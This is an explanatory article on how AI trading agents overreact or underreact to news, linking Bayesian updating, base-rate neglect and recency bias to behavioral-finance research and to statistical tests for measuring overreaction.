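# Overreaction to recent news in AI agents

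## What overreaction to news means for an agent that acts

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly shows a language model new information and carries out the actions the model chooses. Many agents now read news as it arrives and use it to trade shares, bet on elections and other events, or revise a plan they made an hour earlier. An agent overreacts when it moves a belief or a position further on new information than the evidence warrants, and underreacts when it moves less. Psychologists and economists have studied both faults in people for half a century, but research on agents is newer. An agent whose beliefs swing too easily may also trade too often, and every trade costs money.

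Trading agents are now a consumer product. In September 2026, the brokerage Robinhood made agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models available to all of its roughly 29 million customers (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). A customer can set up a "Loop", which checks the market every morning and trades when certain conditions hold, or looks for opportunities overnight. More than 150,000 customers had already opened agent accounts through an earlier, more technical version.

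### From headline to trade

At each decision time, a trading program puts prices and news into a prompt, gets orders from the model and sends them to a broker or a simulator. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, built a typical program of this kind and ran it on historical US stock market data. The model runs after every fifth market close. Its prompt lists up to three recent headlines for each of 56 stocks, along with price data and the current portfolio. The model returns a list of orders (an empty list leaves the portfolio unchanged), and the orders execute at the next day's opening price. Each trade costs five basis points (0.05%), plus charges that grow with the overnight price gap and the size of the order. The next run starts with the resulting portfolio.

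An agent that trades on news forms a belief, treated here as the probability of an event such as a merger, a rate cut or a profit warning, and then turns that belief into an order. Designs differ in what handles the second step. In Wang's benchmark, the model handles both steps and returns only the orders. *Track or Follow?* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two steps. Its model answers fixed questions about each news item with probabilities, such as whether the item is new and whether it helps or harms the company. Ordinary code then sets every position, with a cap on turnover and a buffer for stocks the portfolio already holds. In *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026), language-model analysts write structured reports, a coordinator uses them to set the stock weights and the cash reserve, and fixed rules then execute the trades.

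The loop can repeat very quickly. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,505 agents that traded crypto tokens with their users' real money for 21 days, each taking a turn about every five minutes. The agents made 7.5 million calls to the model and about 300,000 transactions. Roughly 24 turns in 25 therefore ended without a trade, but an agent could still change a belief on any of them.

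### What a headline is worth

How far should a belief move? The answer needs two numbers. The base rate is how often an event of this kind happens, before any news about the particular case. The likelihood ratio is how much more often such a headline appears when the event is coming than when it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, combines them most simply in terms of odds:

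odds after the news = likelihood ratio × odds before the news

Suppose one in ten companies of a certain kind receives a takeover bid within a year. The odds that a given company will receive one are 1:9. Then a headline about takeover talks at that company appears, and such headlines are three times as likely if a bid is coming. The odds become 3:9, a probability of 25%. Counting companies gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such companies, 100 will receive a bid and 900 will not. If the headline appears for 60 of the 100 and 180 of the 900, then 60 of the 240 companies with a headline, or one in four, will receive a bid.

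An agent that ignores the base rate in effect starts from even odds (1:1), multiplies by three, and arrives at 75%. People often reason this way. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) recounts a well-known puzzle about a witness who identifies the color of a cab correctly 80% of the time. Asked how likely the witness is to be right, people most often answer 80%. The correct answer is about 41%, because cabs of the color the witness reported are rare.

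If both agents own the stock only when they think a bid is more likely than not, the first does nothing at 25% and the second buys at 75%. The next day the company issues a denial, which is three times as likely if no bid is coming. This exactly cancels out the headline, so the two news items together should change nothing. The first agent's odds go from 3:9 back to 1:9, and its belief returns to 10% without a trade. The second agent again ignores its earlier belief, multiplies even odds by one third, arrives at 25% and sells. Its two trades cost $10 in total, at five basis points each on a $10,000 position, not counting any loss from a change in price, and its belief is still too high.

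The 25% depends on Benjamin and colleagues' assumption that a person who neglects base rates neglects the previous belief at every update, including beliefs that came from earlier news. An agent that ignored only the original 10% would go from 75% to 50% after the denial. Experiments in which people revise an estimate several times in a row give the assumption some support.

### Errors that look alike

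Several distinct errors can produce the jump to 75%, or something close to it, and writers often run them together. A small extension of Bayes' rule keeps them apart. Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, put one weight on the earlier belief and another on the new evidence. In odds form, with *a* for the first weight and *b* for the second:

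odds after = (likelihood ratio)<sup>b</sup> × (odds before)<sup>a</sup>

Bayes' rule is the case where both weights are 1. Base-rate neglect, giving too little weight to what was known before the new information, means *a* below 1. Overrating the news itself means *b* above 1. Here is the takeover example for five agents that all start at 10%:

| Agent | *a* | *b* | After the headline | After the denial | Same two items, denial first |
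|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 1 | 1 | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| Ignores earlier beliefs | 0 | 1 | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| Half-weights earlier beliefs | ½ | 1 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Double-weights the news | 1 | 2 | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Half-weights both | ½ | ½ | 37% | 30% | 43% |

The third and fourth agents both jump to 50% on the headline, so we can't tell their mistakes apart until the denial. The agent that overrates news also overrates the denial and returns to 10%, while the agent that neglects its earlier belief stays at 25%. The agent in the last row gives the headline less weight than it deserves but still overshoots 25%, because it also discounts the low base rate. Benjamin and colleagues warn that in experiments on people, when the base rate and the news point in opposite directions, a researcher who overlooks base-rate neglect can conclude that subjects overweight news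 they actually underweight.

Ignoring its earlier belief can even make an agent update in the wrong direction. Suppose an agent thinks a merger is 90% likely to go through, then reads a mildly encouraging headline that is three times as likely to appear if the merger goes through as if it fails. The agent should raise its estimate to about 96%. If it ignores its earlier belief, it drops to 75% and might sell on good news.

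The last column of the table shows recency bias, which means giving later information more weight than earlier information of equal value. The agent that ignores earlier beliefs ends at 25% or 75% depending only on which item came last. A milder form of the bias appears whenever *a* is below 1, because each new item shrinks the weight of everything before it. Language models also show signs of recency bias. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) found that they consistently discount past evidence when updating. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), the models' conviction probabilities in courtroom cases fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence.

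Discounting old news is not always a mistake, though. If the world changes, last month's report really is worth less. Benjamin and colleagues locate the difference in what sets the pace. A rational forecaster forgets faster when the world changes faster. A forecaster who neglects base rates forgets faster when more items arrive, whether or not anything has changed. For an agent on a busy news feed this could matter a good deal, since an item with no information in it at all would move the half-weighting agent from 10% to 25%. (Whether people respond to empty information in this way is unsettled; some experiments find it and others do not.)

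Extrapolation means forecasting that a recent trend will continue more strongly than it does. It can happen without a headline or a base rate, as when a forecaster sees that profits rose for three quarters and predicts another steep rise. Neglecting earlier evidence can lead to similar forecasts. Benjamin and colleagues give the example of a fan who thinks a team's ability is fixed and is trying to estimate it. After a few wins, the fan predicts more wins because they give too little weight to older games, not because they believe in streaks.

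Overreaction here means a shift larger than the evidence warrants, whichever of these errors causes it. Some papers use the word more narrowly. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019), for example, uses it only for overweighting the new signal and treats base-rate neglect as a separate bias.

### Why a large move proves nothing by itself

The size of an agent's move means little unless we also know how strong the evidence was. If the takeover headline had been 81 times as likely with a bid coming as without one, as a signed statement from the buyer might be, the agent should have raised its probability of a bid from 10% to 90%. An agent that went only to 75% would have underreacted.

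A quick reversal during one afternoon of trading doesn't show that the agent overreacted either. Augenblick and Rabin describe someone watching two coin tosses and estimating the chance of two heads. The estimate starts at 25%, rises to 50% when the first coin lands heads, and falls to zero when the second lands tails. Both changes are large, and both are correct. On average, though, a rational forecaster cannot keep making large revisions without becoming more certain, and Augenblick and Rabin turn that principle into a statistical test. Comparing beliefs with outcomes across many cases can also reveal overreaction. If the agent puts the chance of a bid at 75% after headlines of this kind, and a bid arrives only a quarter of the time, it overreacts.

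### Trading too much is a separate fault

*OpenPM* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that manage a portfolio of large US stocks, measures turnover as the total value an agent buys and sells divided by the portfolio's average value. An agent that invests its cash once and then holds has a turnover of about 1. With daily rebalancing over 44 trading days, five models had turnovers between 22 and 44. The two that traded most, GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-Max, beat a fund that tracks the S&P 500 before costs but trailed it after losing 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points to costs.

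Such costs look small on each trade but add up quickly. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a review, estimates that costs of 10 to 20 basis points per round trip (a purchase and the later sale) can take 25 to 50 percentage points a year from a system that trades daily. That roughly matches an agent replacing its whole portfolio on each of 250 trading days. The crypto agents that Barton and colleagues recorded paid far more, at 2.3% per swap, so a token had to rise by nearly 5% before buying and selling it broke even. Many studies leave such charges out. Of the 80 trading systems examined in *Agentic Trading*, a survey by Xia, You and colleagues (2026), 47 included explicit transaction costs. The live benchmark *LiveTradeBench* (2025) counts neither fees nor spreads, and the paper acknowledges that this may make strategies that rebalance often look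 better than they are.

Churn means trades or changes of plan that lose more than they gain and are often soon reversed. High turnover isn't always churn, since some frequent trading earns more than it costs. Low turnover doesn't guarantee good returns. In OpenPM's daily test, GPT-5 traded the least of the five models and also earned the least, 4.2%, while Claude Opus 4.7 traded almost as little and earned 13.7%. Each model was run only once, over a single two-month window, which is too little data to rank them.

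Churn is an unreliable sign of overreaction because the rule that converts beliefs into trades can hide overreaction or cause churn without it. Both can happen in the takeover example if only the threshold changes. If the rule is to own the stock above 80%, the agent that ignores base rates never trades, though its belief after the headline is three times the correct one. If the rule is to own it above 20%, as might make sense when a bid would pay very well, the agent with correct beliefs buys at 25% and sells at 10%, while the other buys at 75% and holds at 25%. The better forecaster then pays for one more trade than the worse one. A no-trade band, a range around the target position within which the agent leaves its position alone, would cut the trading without improving either agent's forecast.

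Agents in real fleets also trade for reasons that involve no belief about the news. In the second fleet that Barton and colleagues studied, users could set a trading frequency with a slider and also write a strategy in plain words. Agents traded far above the set frequency when following the written strategy required it. The display also affected what they bought. Agents bought the asset in third place on the list of top gainers, the last place they could see, 1.75 times as often as the asset in fourth place. An auditor who saw only the trades might well have mistaken them for reactions to the news.

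Wang's benchmark includes an example of the opposite case. All five models that traded actively favored stocks with good news. The sixth, Llama 3.2 3B, made between 1 and 20 decisions per run and usually bought one stock and kept it, so its trading record could not have shown even a severe misjudgment of the headlines. To tie churn to overreaction, an observer needs both the order and the probability behind it, and then has to correct the probability while holding the trading rule fixed. This can't be done with an agent that returns only orders, but a design like that of Feng and colleagues also records the probabilities.

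## What behavioral finance says about people and news

Research on human investors rarely records both what they believe and what orders they place. Psychologists ask people for probabilities in tasks with a known right answer, but those people seldom trade. Financial economists have decades of prices and trades, but they usually have to infer what the traders believed. Behavioral finance, the field that uses psychology to explain markets, connects the two kinds of evidence with theories of how people revise beliefs. In all of these theories, people misjudge news in predictable ways, but the kind of news they overreact to differs from theory to theory.

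### Striking evidence and reliable evidence

In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards found that people revise their beliefs in the right direction but not far enough. He estimated that people needed two to five observations to change their minds as much as one should have. Soon afterwards Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that even researchers trained in statistics made the opposite error, drawing overly strong conclusions from small samples.

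Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky argued that people both overreact and underreact to evidence because they focus on its strength and neglect its weight. Strength is how extreme or striking the evidence is, and weight is how reliable it is. In a letter of recommendation, strength is the warmth of the praise and weight is the writer's credibility. People therefore overreact to evidence that is striking but unreliable and underreact to evidence that is reliable but unremarkable.

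Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, a report to the US Air Force, enclosed an early version of this work with the full results. Sixteen Stanford students imagined spinning a coin that lands on one side three times in five, without knowing which side. They looked at 12 samples of spins and judged how likely it was that the coin favored heads, with a $20 prize for the most accurate student. Each head multiplies the odds by 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4) and each tail cancels one head, so only the lead of heads over tails matters. A lead of three gives odds of about 3.4 to 1, or 77%, whether the coin was spun three times or 17 times. The students saw it differently:

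| Sample | Correct probability | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 heads, 0 tails | 77% | 85% |
| 6 heads, 3 tails | 77% | 67% |
| 10 heads, 7 tails | 77% | 59.5% |
| 5 heads, 0 tails | 88% | 92.5% |
| 11 heads, 6 tails | 88% | 64.5% |
| 19 heads, 14 tails | 88% | 60% |

The students overshot by at most 8 points but undershot by as much as 28. There were only sixteen students, but Tversky (1992), in the final *Decision Under Conflict* report, says the same pattern appeared in general-knowledge questions and in predictions of how people would behave.

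Another of these experiments is closer to reading news. Fifty students judged which of two types of coin had produced a sample of 12 spins, nine of which landed heads. When one coin lands heads 60% of the time and the other 50%, the probability that the sample came from the 60% coin is 72%, and the students' median estimate was 75%. When the other coin lands heads only 25% of the time, the correct probability rises to 99.8%, but the median estimate rose only to 80%. The students considered how well the sample fitted the 60% coin but gave little thought to how badly it fitted the other. Investors make the same mistake when they notice that a headline fits a coming merger but don't consider how often such headlines appear when no merger is coming.

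*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2025) makes this claim simpler and more general. People usually know which way to revise a belief but not exactly how far, so their reactions tend toward a moderate size, which is too large for weak news and too small for strong news. The paper reports this pattern in abstract experiments, sports betting and financial markets.

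In the two-weight formula from the previous section, this means *b*, the weight on the news, is not a fixed number. Suppose a person reacts correctly to news with a likelihood ratio of 3, but treats a ratio of 1.3 as if it were 1.7 and a ratio of 81 as if it were 9. Starting from even odds, the weak news moves this person to 63% instead of the correct 57%, and the strong news moves them to only 90% instead of almost 99%. Researchers would find overreaction if they tested this person only with weak news, and underreaction if they used only strong news.

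Not every experiment fits this pattern. In *Disentangling Suboptimal Updating*, Agranov and Reshidi (2024) found that people who started from even odds and received one signal mostly gave the exact right answer, even when that answer was close to 100%. The task may have been too easy, since an 80% accurate signal makes the answer 80% and people could just copy the number. Mistakes appeared when people had to combine two signals, and they grew as the signals became more accurate and as the gap between their accuracies widened. For example, if an 85% accurate signal points to failure and an 80% accurate one points to success, the chance of success is 41%, starting from even odds. With accuracies of 97% and 92%, the gap is still five points but the chance falls to 26%, and people did not fully adjust for this.

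The number of possible outcomes may also affect how people react to news. Agranov and Reshidi describe a model by Ba and colleagues in which people underreact when there are only two possible outcomes and overreact when there are more. If that is right, the same person could underreact to news when betting on whether a bill will pass and overreact when forecasting a share price.

### Single reports and long runs

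Stock prices also seem to show both underreaction and overreaction. Economists look for them in how prices move after the news. If investors underreact to a good report, the price keeps rising as they catch up, whereas it later falls back if they overreact.

The standard example of underreaction is the drift in stock prices after earnings announcements. Researchers rank companies by how far their latest quarterly earnings exceeded those of a year earlier, relative to how much the company's earnings usually vary. *A model of investor sentiment* (Barberis, Shleifer and Vishny, 1998) cites a survey by Victor Bernard in which the top group returned 4.2% more than the bottom group over the next 60 trading days, after adjustment for risk, even though the earnings were already public. Bernard's explanation was that a rise in earnings tends to carry over modestly into the next quarter or two, but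 investors value the company as if it did not.

The classic study of overreaction is De Bondt and Thaler (1985), *Does the Stock Market Overreact?* Using US stock returns going back to the 1920s, they repeatedly formed one portfolio of the 35 stocks that had done worst over the previous three years and another of the 35 that had done best. Over the next three years, the past losers beat the market by 19.6% on average, and the past winners trailed it by about 5%. De Bondt and Thaler concluded that investors had become too gloomy about the losers and too hopeful about the winners.

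Barberis and colleagues modeled a single investor who both underreacts and overreacts to news. In their model, a company's earnings follow a random walk, so each change is equally likely to be up or down whatever came before. But the investor believes the company is always in one of two regimes, one where earnings changes tend to reverse and one where they tend to continue. He thinks a rise follows a rise a third of the time in the reversing regime and three quarters of the time in the continuing one. He also believes that regimes seldom switch and that the reversing one is more common. After each earnings report, he correctly applies Bayes' rule to judge which regime the company is in.

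In one simulated history, when a rise came after a stretch of alternating ups and downs, the investor was 94% sure that the reversing regime was in force. He therefore put the chance of another rise at only 39%, when the true chance was 50%. This is underreaction, because he expected part of the good news to be reversed. After five rises in a row, his confidence in the reversing regime had dropped to 36%, and he had begun to extrapolate, putting the chance of a sixth rise at about 54%.

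Barberis and colleagues then simulated 2,000 companies for six years and compared the next year's returns of companies whose earnings had only risen with those of companies whose earnings had only fallen:

| Years in a row | Return after rises minus return after falls |
|---|---|
| 1 | +3.9 percentage points |
| 2 | +1.3 |
| 3 | −0.7 |
| 4 | −3.1 |

The change of sign is the main result, because the sizes of the effects depend on simplifications in the model. The result is less impressive than it looks, because Barberis and colleagues built the model to reproduce facts they already knew and chose values that would produce both effects. They acknowledge that psychological research did not establish how long a run must be before people overreact to it. The model is also known to be wrong about companies with several good years behind them. It predicts overreaction to a surprising quarter, but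 even these companies show drift.

Some of the same behavior appears in a laboratory experiment by Andreassen and Kraus, described by Barberis and colleagues. University students saw a series of stock prices and could trade at each one. They generally sold after rises and bought after falls, even when the series was a random walk. They did this less when the series had a visible trend, but it is unclear whether they began to chase the trend.

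### Forecasts that overshoot and come back

*Diagnostic Expectations and Credit Cycles* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2017) starts from a different tendency. People overestimate how common a trait is in a group when it is more common there than elsewhere. About 10% of Irish people have red hair, compared with 1% of people worldwide, so people associate red hair with the Irish and overestimate how many of them have it. People underestimate how common dark hair is in Ireland because, although it is the most common color there, it is even more common elsewhere.

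The same habit applied to news means that people exaggerate whichever outcomes the news has made more likely. In the model, a person judges the probability of each future outcome as

judged probability ∝ true probability × (true probability ÷ probability before the news)<sup>θ</sup>

where ∝ means "in proportion to", because the results still have to add up to 100%. The number θ (theta) measures how strong the habit is, and at zero the person is rational. With θ at 1, the same formula applied to hair color raises the share of redheads in Ireland from 10% to 41%. For a quantity that varies in a bell curve around its forecast, the formula reduces to a simple rule:

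forecast = rational forecast + θ × (rational forecast − rational forecast before the news)

Suppose good news should raise the forecast of a company's profit growth from 4% to 6%. With θ at one half, the forecast rises to 7%. If nothing further happens, the next forecast falls back to 6%, because there is no new change to exaggerate. An investor who follows these forecasts buys too much on the news and then sells some of it without any new information.

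Bordalo and colleagues call this a "kernel of truth", meaning that beliefs move in the right direction but too far. If a surprise carries no information about the future, the rational forecast does not change, so there is no change to exaggerate. This implies that people will not overreact in a series with no persistence. In a forecasting game run by Afrouzi and colleagues, however, people overreacted most when persistence was low.

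Professional forecasts of bond markets give the theory some support. Bordalo and colleagues used a survey of around 40 panelists from major financial institutions, covering 64 quarters from 1999 to 2014. The panelists forecast the credit spread, which is the extra yield on medium-grade corporate bonds over US government bonds. When the spread had been one percentage point higher over the past year, it was on average 0.39 points higher over the next year, but the panelists forecast 0.65. They overestimated how long good and bad times would last. The sample is small, with 64 overlapping observations and a single great financial crisis, and Bordalo and colleagues say they lack the data for a stringent test.

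The model has no natural place for underreaction, so it cannot explain the drift after earnings announcements without help from some other theory.

### Beliefs that never settle

In Benjamin and colleagues' model, base-rate neglect does not require a false picture of the company or an exaggerated outcome. It caused an overreaction to a single headline in the takeover example, and its effects are stranger over a long stream of news.

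The agent that gives half weight to its earlier belief counts the newest item in full, the one before it at half, the one before that at a quarter, and so on. These weights never add up to more than two, so the agent's belief never reflects more than two items' worth of evidence, however many it has read. If every item is three times as likely when a bid is coming as when one isn't, the agent's odds can approach 9 to 1 but never pass it. A hundred encouraging headlines in a row therefore leave it at 90%, where a Bayesian would be practically certain. One denial then drops it to 50%.

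So the same agent overreacts to some evidence and is too unsure after other evidence. Benjamin and colleagues illustrate this with a medical test that is 90% accurate, for a disease that 5% of the people tested have. After a positive result, the probability of disease is 32%, but a person who ignores the base rate puts it at 90%. After a negative result, which 86% of the people tested get, the probability is under 1%, but the same person puts it at 10%. Evidence usually agrees with what was already likely, and in those cases neglecting the base rate makes people too unsure.

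People also make the wrong-way update described earlier, losing confidence after encouraging evidence. In one of Griffin and Tversky's experiments, students knew that a coin had a 90% chance of favoring heads. After six heads in ten spins, they should have raised their estimate to 95%, but their median answer was 70%.

Benjamin and colleagues report pooled estimates of how people weigh earlier beliefs and new evidence in experiments with beads and coins. When people updated several times in a row, they gave their earlier beliefs a weight of 0.88 and the new evidence a weight of only 0.53, where both should be 1. With those weights, the takeover headline would raise a 10% belief to 21%, less than the correct 25%. In experiments with a single update, the weight on the base rate was lower, at 0.61. With that weight and the same 0.53 for the evidence, the headline would raise the belief to 32%.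 The average person therefore underreacts or overreacts to the same headline depending on which estimate applies, and neither estimate comes from people reading real news.

Ashinoff and colleagues tested the predictions about order. In the first of two online studies, 151 people watched eight beads come out of a hidden box and estimated after each bead which of two boxes they were coming from. Some sequences had the same beads as others in reverse order. People's estimates leaned toward the most recent beads, and they reacted less to beads that agreed with what they already believed. The researchers suggest that people hold their earlier beliefs only vaguely in mind, which would make it partly sensible to rely on them less.

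Agranov and Reshidi took the numbers from a classic base-rate problem, presented the base rate as a second signal, and showed people both signals together. The average answers were statistically indistinguishable from the correct ones. This surprisingly easy change helped much more than paying people more for accuracy or giving them plenty of feedback, which researchers had studied for decades. When people saw the signals one after the other, the later one influenced them too much, in both easy and hard problems.

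### Old news, eye-catching stocks and the cost of acting

People should not react to a news story they have already read. Tetlock (2011), in *All the News That's Fit to Reprint*, measured how stale each story about a company was by comparing its wording with the previous ten stories about the same company. Share prices moved less after stale stories than after fresh ones. But the moves after stale stories tended to reverse over the following week, which suggests that they were mistakes. Individual investors traded more aggressively on stale news, and the reversals were larger in stocks where these investors were more active.

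*Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (Barber and Odean, 2000) provides the best-known evidence on overtrading, though it did not examine news. It followed 66,465 households with accounts at a large US discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The households that traded most earned 11.4% a year after costs, while the market returned 17.9%. Before costs, they did about as well as households that hardly traded, so their lower returns came from commissions and spreads rather than especially bad stock picks. Barber and Odean blamed overconfidence, but they did not have data on the households' beliefs, so we can't tell from the study how many of the trades began with a misread headline.

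People may buy a stock in the news because they noticed it, rather than because they overreacted to the news. *All That Glitters*, a later study by the same two economists (Barber and Odean, 2008), found that individual investors are net buyers of stocks that catch attention: those in the news, those with unusually heavy trading, and those with an extreme price move the day before. They bought after large falls as well as large rises, whereas overreaction to bad news would have made them sell. Barber and Odean's preferred explanation is that investors have to find a stock to buy among thousands, but mostly sell only stocks they already own. The crypto agents that favored tokens they could see on a list of top gainers may have had a similar problem.

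*The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets* (Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2001) reports two laboratory experiments showing that the strength and weight of information affect people's confidence, how they trade, the resulting prices and who ends up richer.

### Fama's objection

Eugene Fama, the economist most closely associated with the idea that markets are efficient, thought that much of this evidence could be due to chance. In *Market Efficiency, Long-Term Returns, and Behavioral Finance* (1998), he noted that studies of stock prices find overreaction about as often as underreaction. If prices were right on average, researchers who examined enough events would find some of each by chance. Many long-run results, he added, shrink or vanish when researchers measure returns in another reasonable way. In his view, a serious rival theory would have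 to predict in advance which events cause overreaction and which cause underreaction, so that it could be tested.

One reply is that the two errors follow a pattern. Underreaction tends to follow single announcements and last for months, while overreaction tends to follow years of similar news. This is a fair point, but the theorists knew the pattern before they wrote the theories. Dividend cuts show how flexible the theories are. Share prices keep falling after a company cuts its dividend, which looks like underreaction. But cuts usually come after a run of bad earnings, when the model of Barberis and colleagues would seem to predict overreaction. They answer that a dividend cut is a different kind of news and does not belong to the run. That may be right, but unless someone defines beforehand what belongs to a run, the theory can fit either result.

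Evidence about investors' beliefs is a better answer to Fama and Kenneth French's argument that past losers earn more simply because they are riskier. Barberis and colleagues cite work by Rafael La Porta, who sorted stocks by analysts' forecasts of long-term growth. The stocks with the highest forecasts later earned much lower returns, and on average they fell when the companies next announced earnings. Risk alone does not easily explain why investors would be disappointed when they learned the actual earnings.

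The objection barely applies to laboratory results, because the experimenter can calculate the right answer instead of inferring it from later prices. The finding on weak and strong signals also comes close to what Fama asked for. It predicts the direction of the error, and it held in betting and financial markets as well as in experiments.

Stock prices give stronger evidence of underreaction than of overreaction. Fama accepted that the drift after earnings announcements, a sign of underreaction, had survived repeated checks. He and French also thought that their risk model could explain the long-run reversals that De Bondt and Thaler attributed to overreaction, but not the tendency of stocks that have recently done well to keep doing well for several months. Anyone who expects an agent to overreact on the grounds that investors do is relying on the weaker part of the market evidence.

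### What the theories predict for agents

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may have picked up some of these habits, but evidence about people can only suggest what to test for in agents. Researchers can give an agent the same question many times with one detail changed, which they can't do with stock market data.

The clearest prediction is that an agent with the human fault would respond differently to items that have the same likelihood ratio but are presented differently. A dramatic quotation from an unnamed insider and a dry table in a regulatory filing might be equally good evidence of a coming bid, but the agent would update too much on the quotation and too little on the table. The strength of the evidence needs a separate test, with likelihood ratios from barely above 1 to 50 or more, because an agent could overreact at one end of that range and underreact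 at the other. The simplest test is to repeat a story in different words. An agent that has already taken the first version into account should not change its estimate.

Runs of news are where the theories part ways. Suppose an agent begins at 10% and reads five separate encouraging items, each three times as likely if a bid is coming. Here is the correct belief after each item, beside that of the agent that half-weights its earlier beliefs:

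| Items read | Correct belief | Half-weights earlier beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 75% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 87% |
| 5 | 96% | 89% |

The neglectful agent is overconfident at first and underconfident later. The investor imagined by Barberis and colleagues instead reacts too little at first and too much later, though in his case the run contains no information about the next change. An agent behaves like that investor if it reads a random series of profits and grows steadily more certain that the next will rise. It behaves as Bordalo and colleagues predict if its forecast jumps on good news and slips back the next day, when nothing has happened.

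## How overreaction is measured

Rational forecasters, like overreacting ones, sometimes raise a forecast on good news and lower it the next day, so that pattern alone doesn't show overreaction. Researchers have five main tests for distinguishing overreaction from rational updating. The tests compare an agent's beliefs with later outcomes, with the agent's own earlier beliefs, with a correct answer calculated in advance, or with the beliefs of a human crowd. Every test misses some cases, and two tests can give opposite results for the same agent.

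### Errors that follow revisions

If a forecaster overreacts, the forecasts it raises tend to turn out too high and the ones it lowers too low. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, test for such patterns with a regression:

outcome − new forecast = constant + *β* × (new forecast − old forecast)

The left side is the forecast error, and the bracket on the right is the revision, the difference between two forecasts of the same future value. The slope *β* is the error-on-revision coefficient. It is zero for a forecaster who uses news correctly, because then the revision does not help predict the error. A negative value indicates overreaction, and a positive value indicates underreaction.

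The simplest example is a series with no persistence, where each value is drawn independently around zero. An agent starts with a forecast of 0 for the next value. Then a value of 10 arrives and the agent raises its forecast to 4, though 0 is still the best forecast. The revision is +4, and since the next value will be 0 on average, the average error is −4. After a value of −10, the revision is −4 and the average error is +4. If we plot average error against revision, the line through these two points has a slope of −1.

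The same forecast of 4 could also be an underreaction. If 60% of each value carried over to the next, the right forecast after a 10 would be 6. The revision of +4 would then be followed by an average error of +2, and the slope would be positive.

The coefficient is a poor measure of the size of the mistake. In the series with no persistence, an agent that raised its forecast only to 1 would also get a slope of −1, because the revision and the error shrink in proportion. The slope also depends on the agent's earlier forecasts. If the agent carried 40% of the latest value into its forecasts for both one and two steps ahead, the slope would be −0.5.

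Coibion and Gorodnichenko designed the regression for the average forecast of a group, which can seem to underreact even when nobody has misjudged anything they read. Suppose good news should raise everyone's forecast from 0 to 6, but only half the group has read it. The average forecast rises to 3, the outcome is 6 on average, and the slope is +1. For US inflation forecasts from 1969 to 2010, Coibion and Gorodnichenko found a slope of 1.23. If the slope arises this way, a forecaster takes in new information only every six or seven months.

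In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) ran the regression on both average and individual forecasts for 22 series of professional forecasts. The slope was positive (underreaction) for the average forecast in 17 series, but negative (overreaction) for individual forecasters in 14. For US nominal GDP, it was +0.56 for the average and −0.22 for individuals. A researcher who averages the forecasts of several agents that read different news could therefore find underreaction even if each agent overreacts.

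Pooling individual forecasts in one regression can also give misleading results. A forecaster who is always too optimistic keeps lowering forecasts that are still too high, which pushes the slope up and can hide overreaction. Bordalo and colleagues addressed this by running a separate regression for each forecaster, though each regression then had few observations.

A positive slope can arise without any misjudgment. Coibion and Gorodnichenko show that a forecaster who knows the right answer but dislikes changing a published forecast would also produce one. An agent instructed to stay consistent might do the same.

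### Movement without learning

Excess movement, the test that Augenblick and Rabin built on their coin-toss principle, needs no outcomes. If a belief goes from *p* to *q*, then

excess movement = (*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)]

Excess movement is the squared change in a forecaster's belief minus the fall in their uncertainty. Uncertainty is measured as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gives. It is 0.25 at 50%, 0.09 at 10%, and zero at certainty. If the forecaster revises the probability several times, the tester adds up the excess movement from each revision. A rational forecaster's total is zero on average.

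Here are the two paths from the takeover example, in which a headline about talks is followed by a denial:

| Agent | Path | Squared changes | Fall in uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 10%, 25%, 10% | 0.045 | 0 | 0.045 |
| Ignores earlier beliefs | 10%, 75%, 25% | 0.67 | −0.10 | 0.77 |

The rational agent also has positive excess movement after the headline, so a positive value on one path is not enough to show overreaction. That takes an average over many paths, including those of companies with no dramatic news. In the example, the rational agent raises its belief to 25% for each of the 240 companies with the headline, out of 1,000, with an excess movement of 0.12. For the other 760, the lack of a headline is mild evidence against a bid, so the agent lowers its belief to about 5%, with an excess movement of −0.038. Its average excess movement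 across all 1,000 companies is exactly zero.

The agent that ignores base rates moves to 75% with a headline and 33% without one, and its excess movement averages 0.27. A tester who kept only the companies with headlines would find that both agents overreact.

Augenblick and Rabin suggest applying the test only when the squared changes in the data add up to at least 3. A rational forecaster who starts each question at 10% and follows it until the outcome is known would reach that total after about 33 questions. A single path can be enough only if it is extreme. For example, a rational forecaster who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of making nine swings between 25% and 75%.

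Dividing the total movement in beliefs by the total fall in uncertainty gives a ratio that can be compared across datasets. The ratio is 1 for a rational forecaster. In a forecasting tournament with 3,408 people and 291 world events, it was 1.20, so people's beliefs moved 20% too much.

For one step from belief *p* to belief *q*, the formula simplifies to (1 − 2*p*)(*q* − *p*), which is positive when the belief moves toward 50% and negative when it moves away. Excess movement therefore measures a tendency to move back toward 50%. It is always zero when the starting belief is exactly 50%, so it is useless for the many laboratory tasks that start from even odds and give a single piece of evidence.

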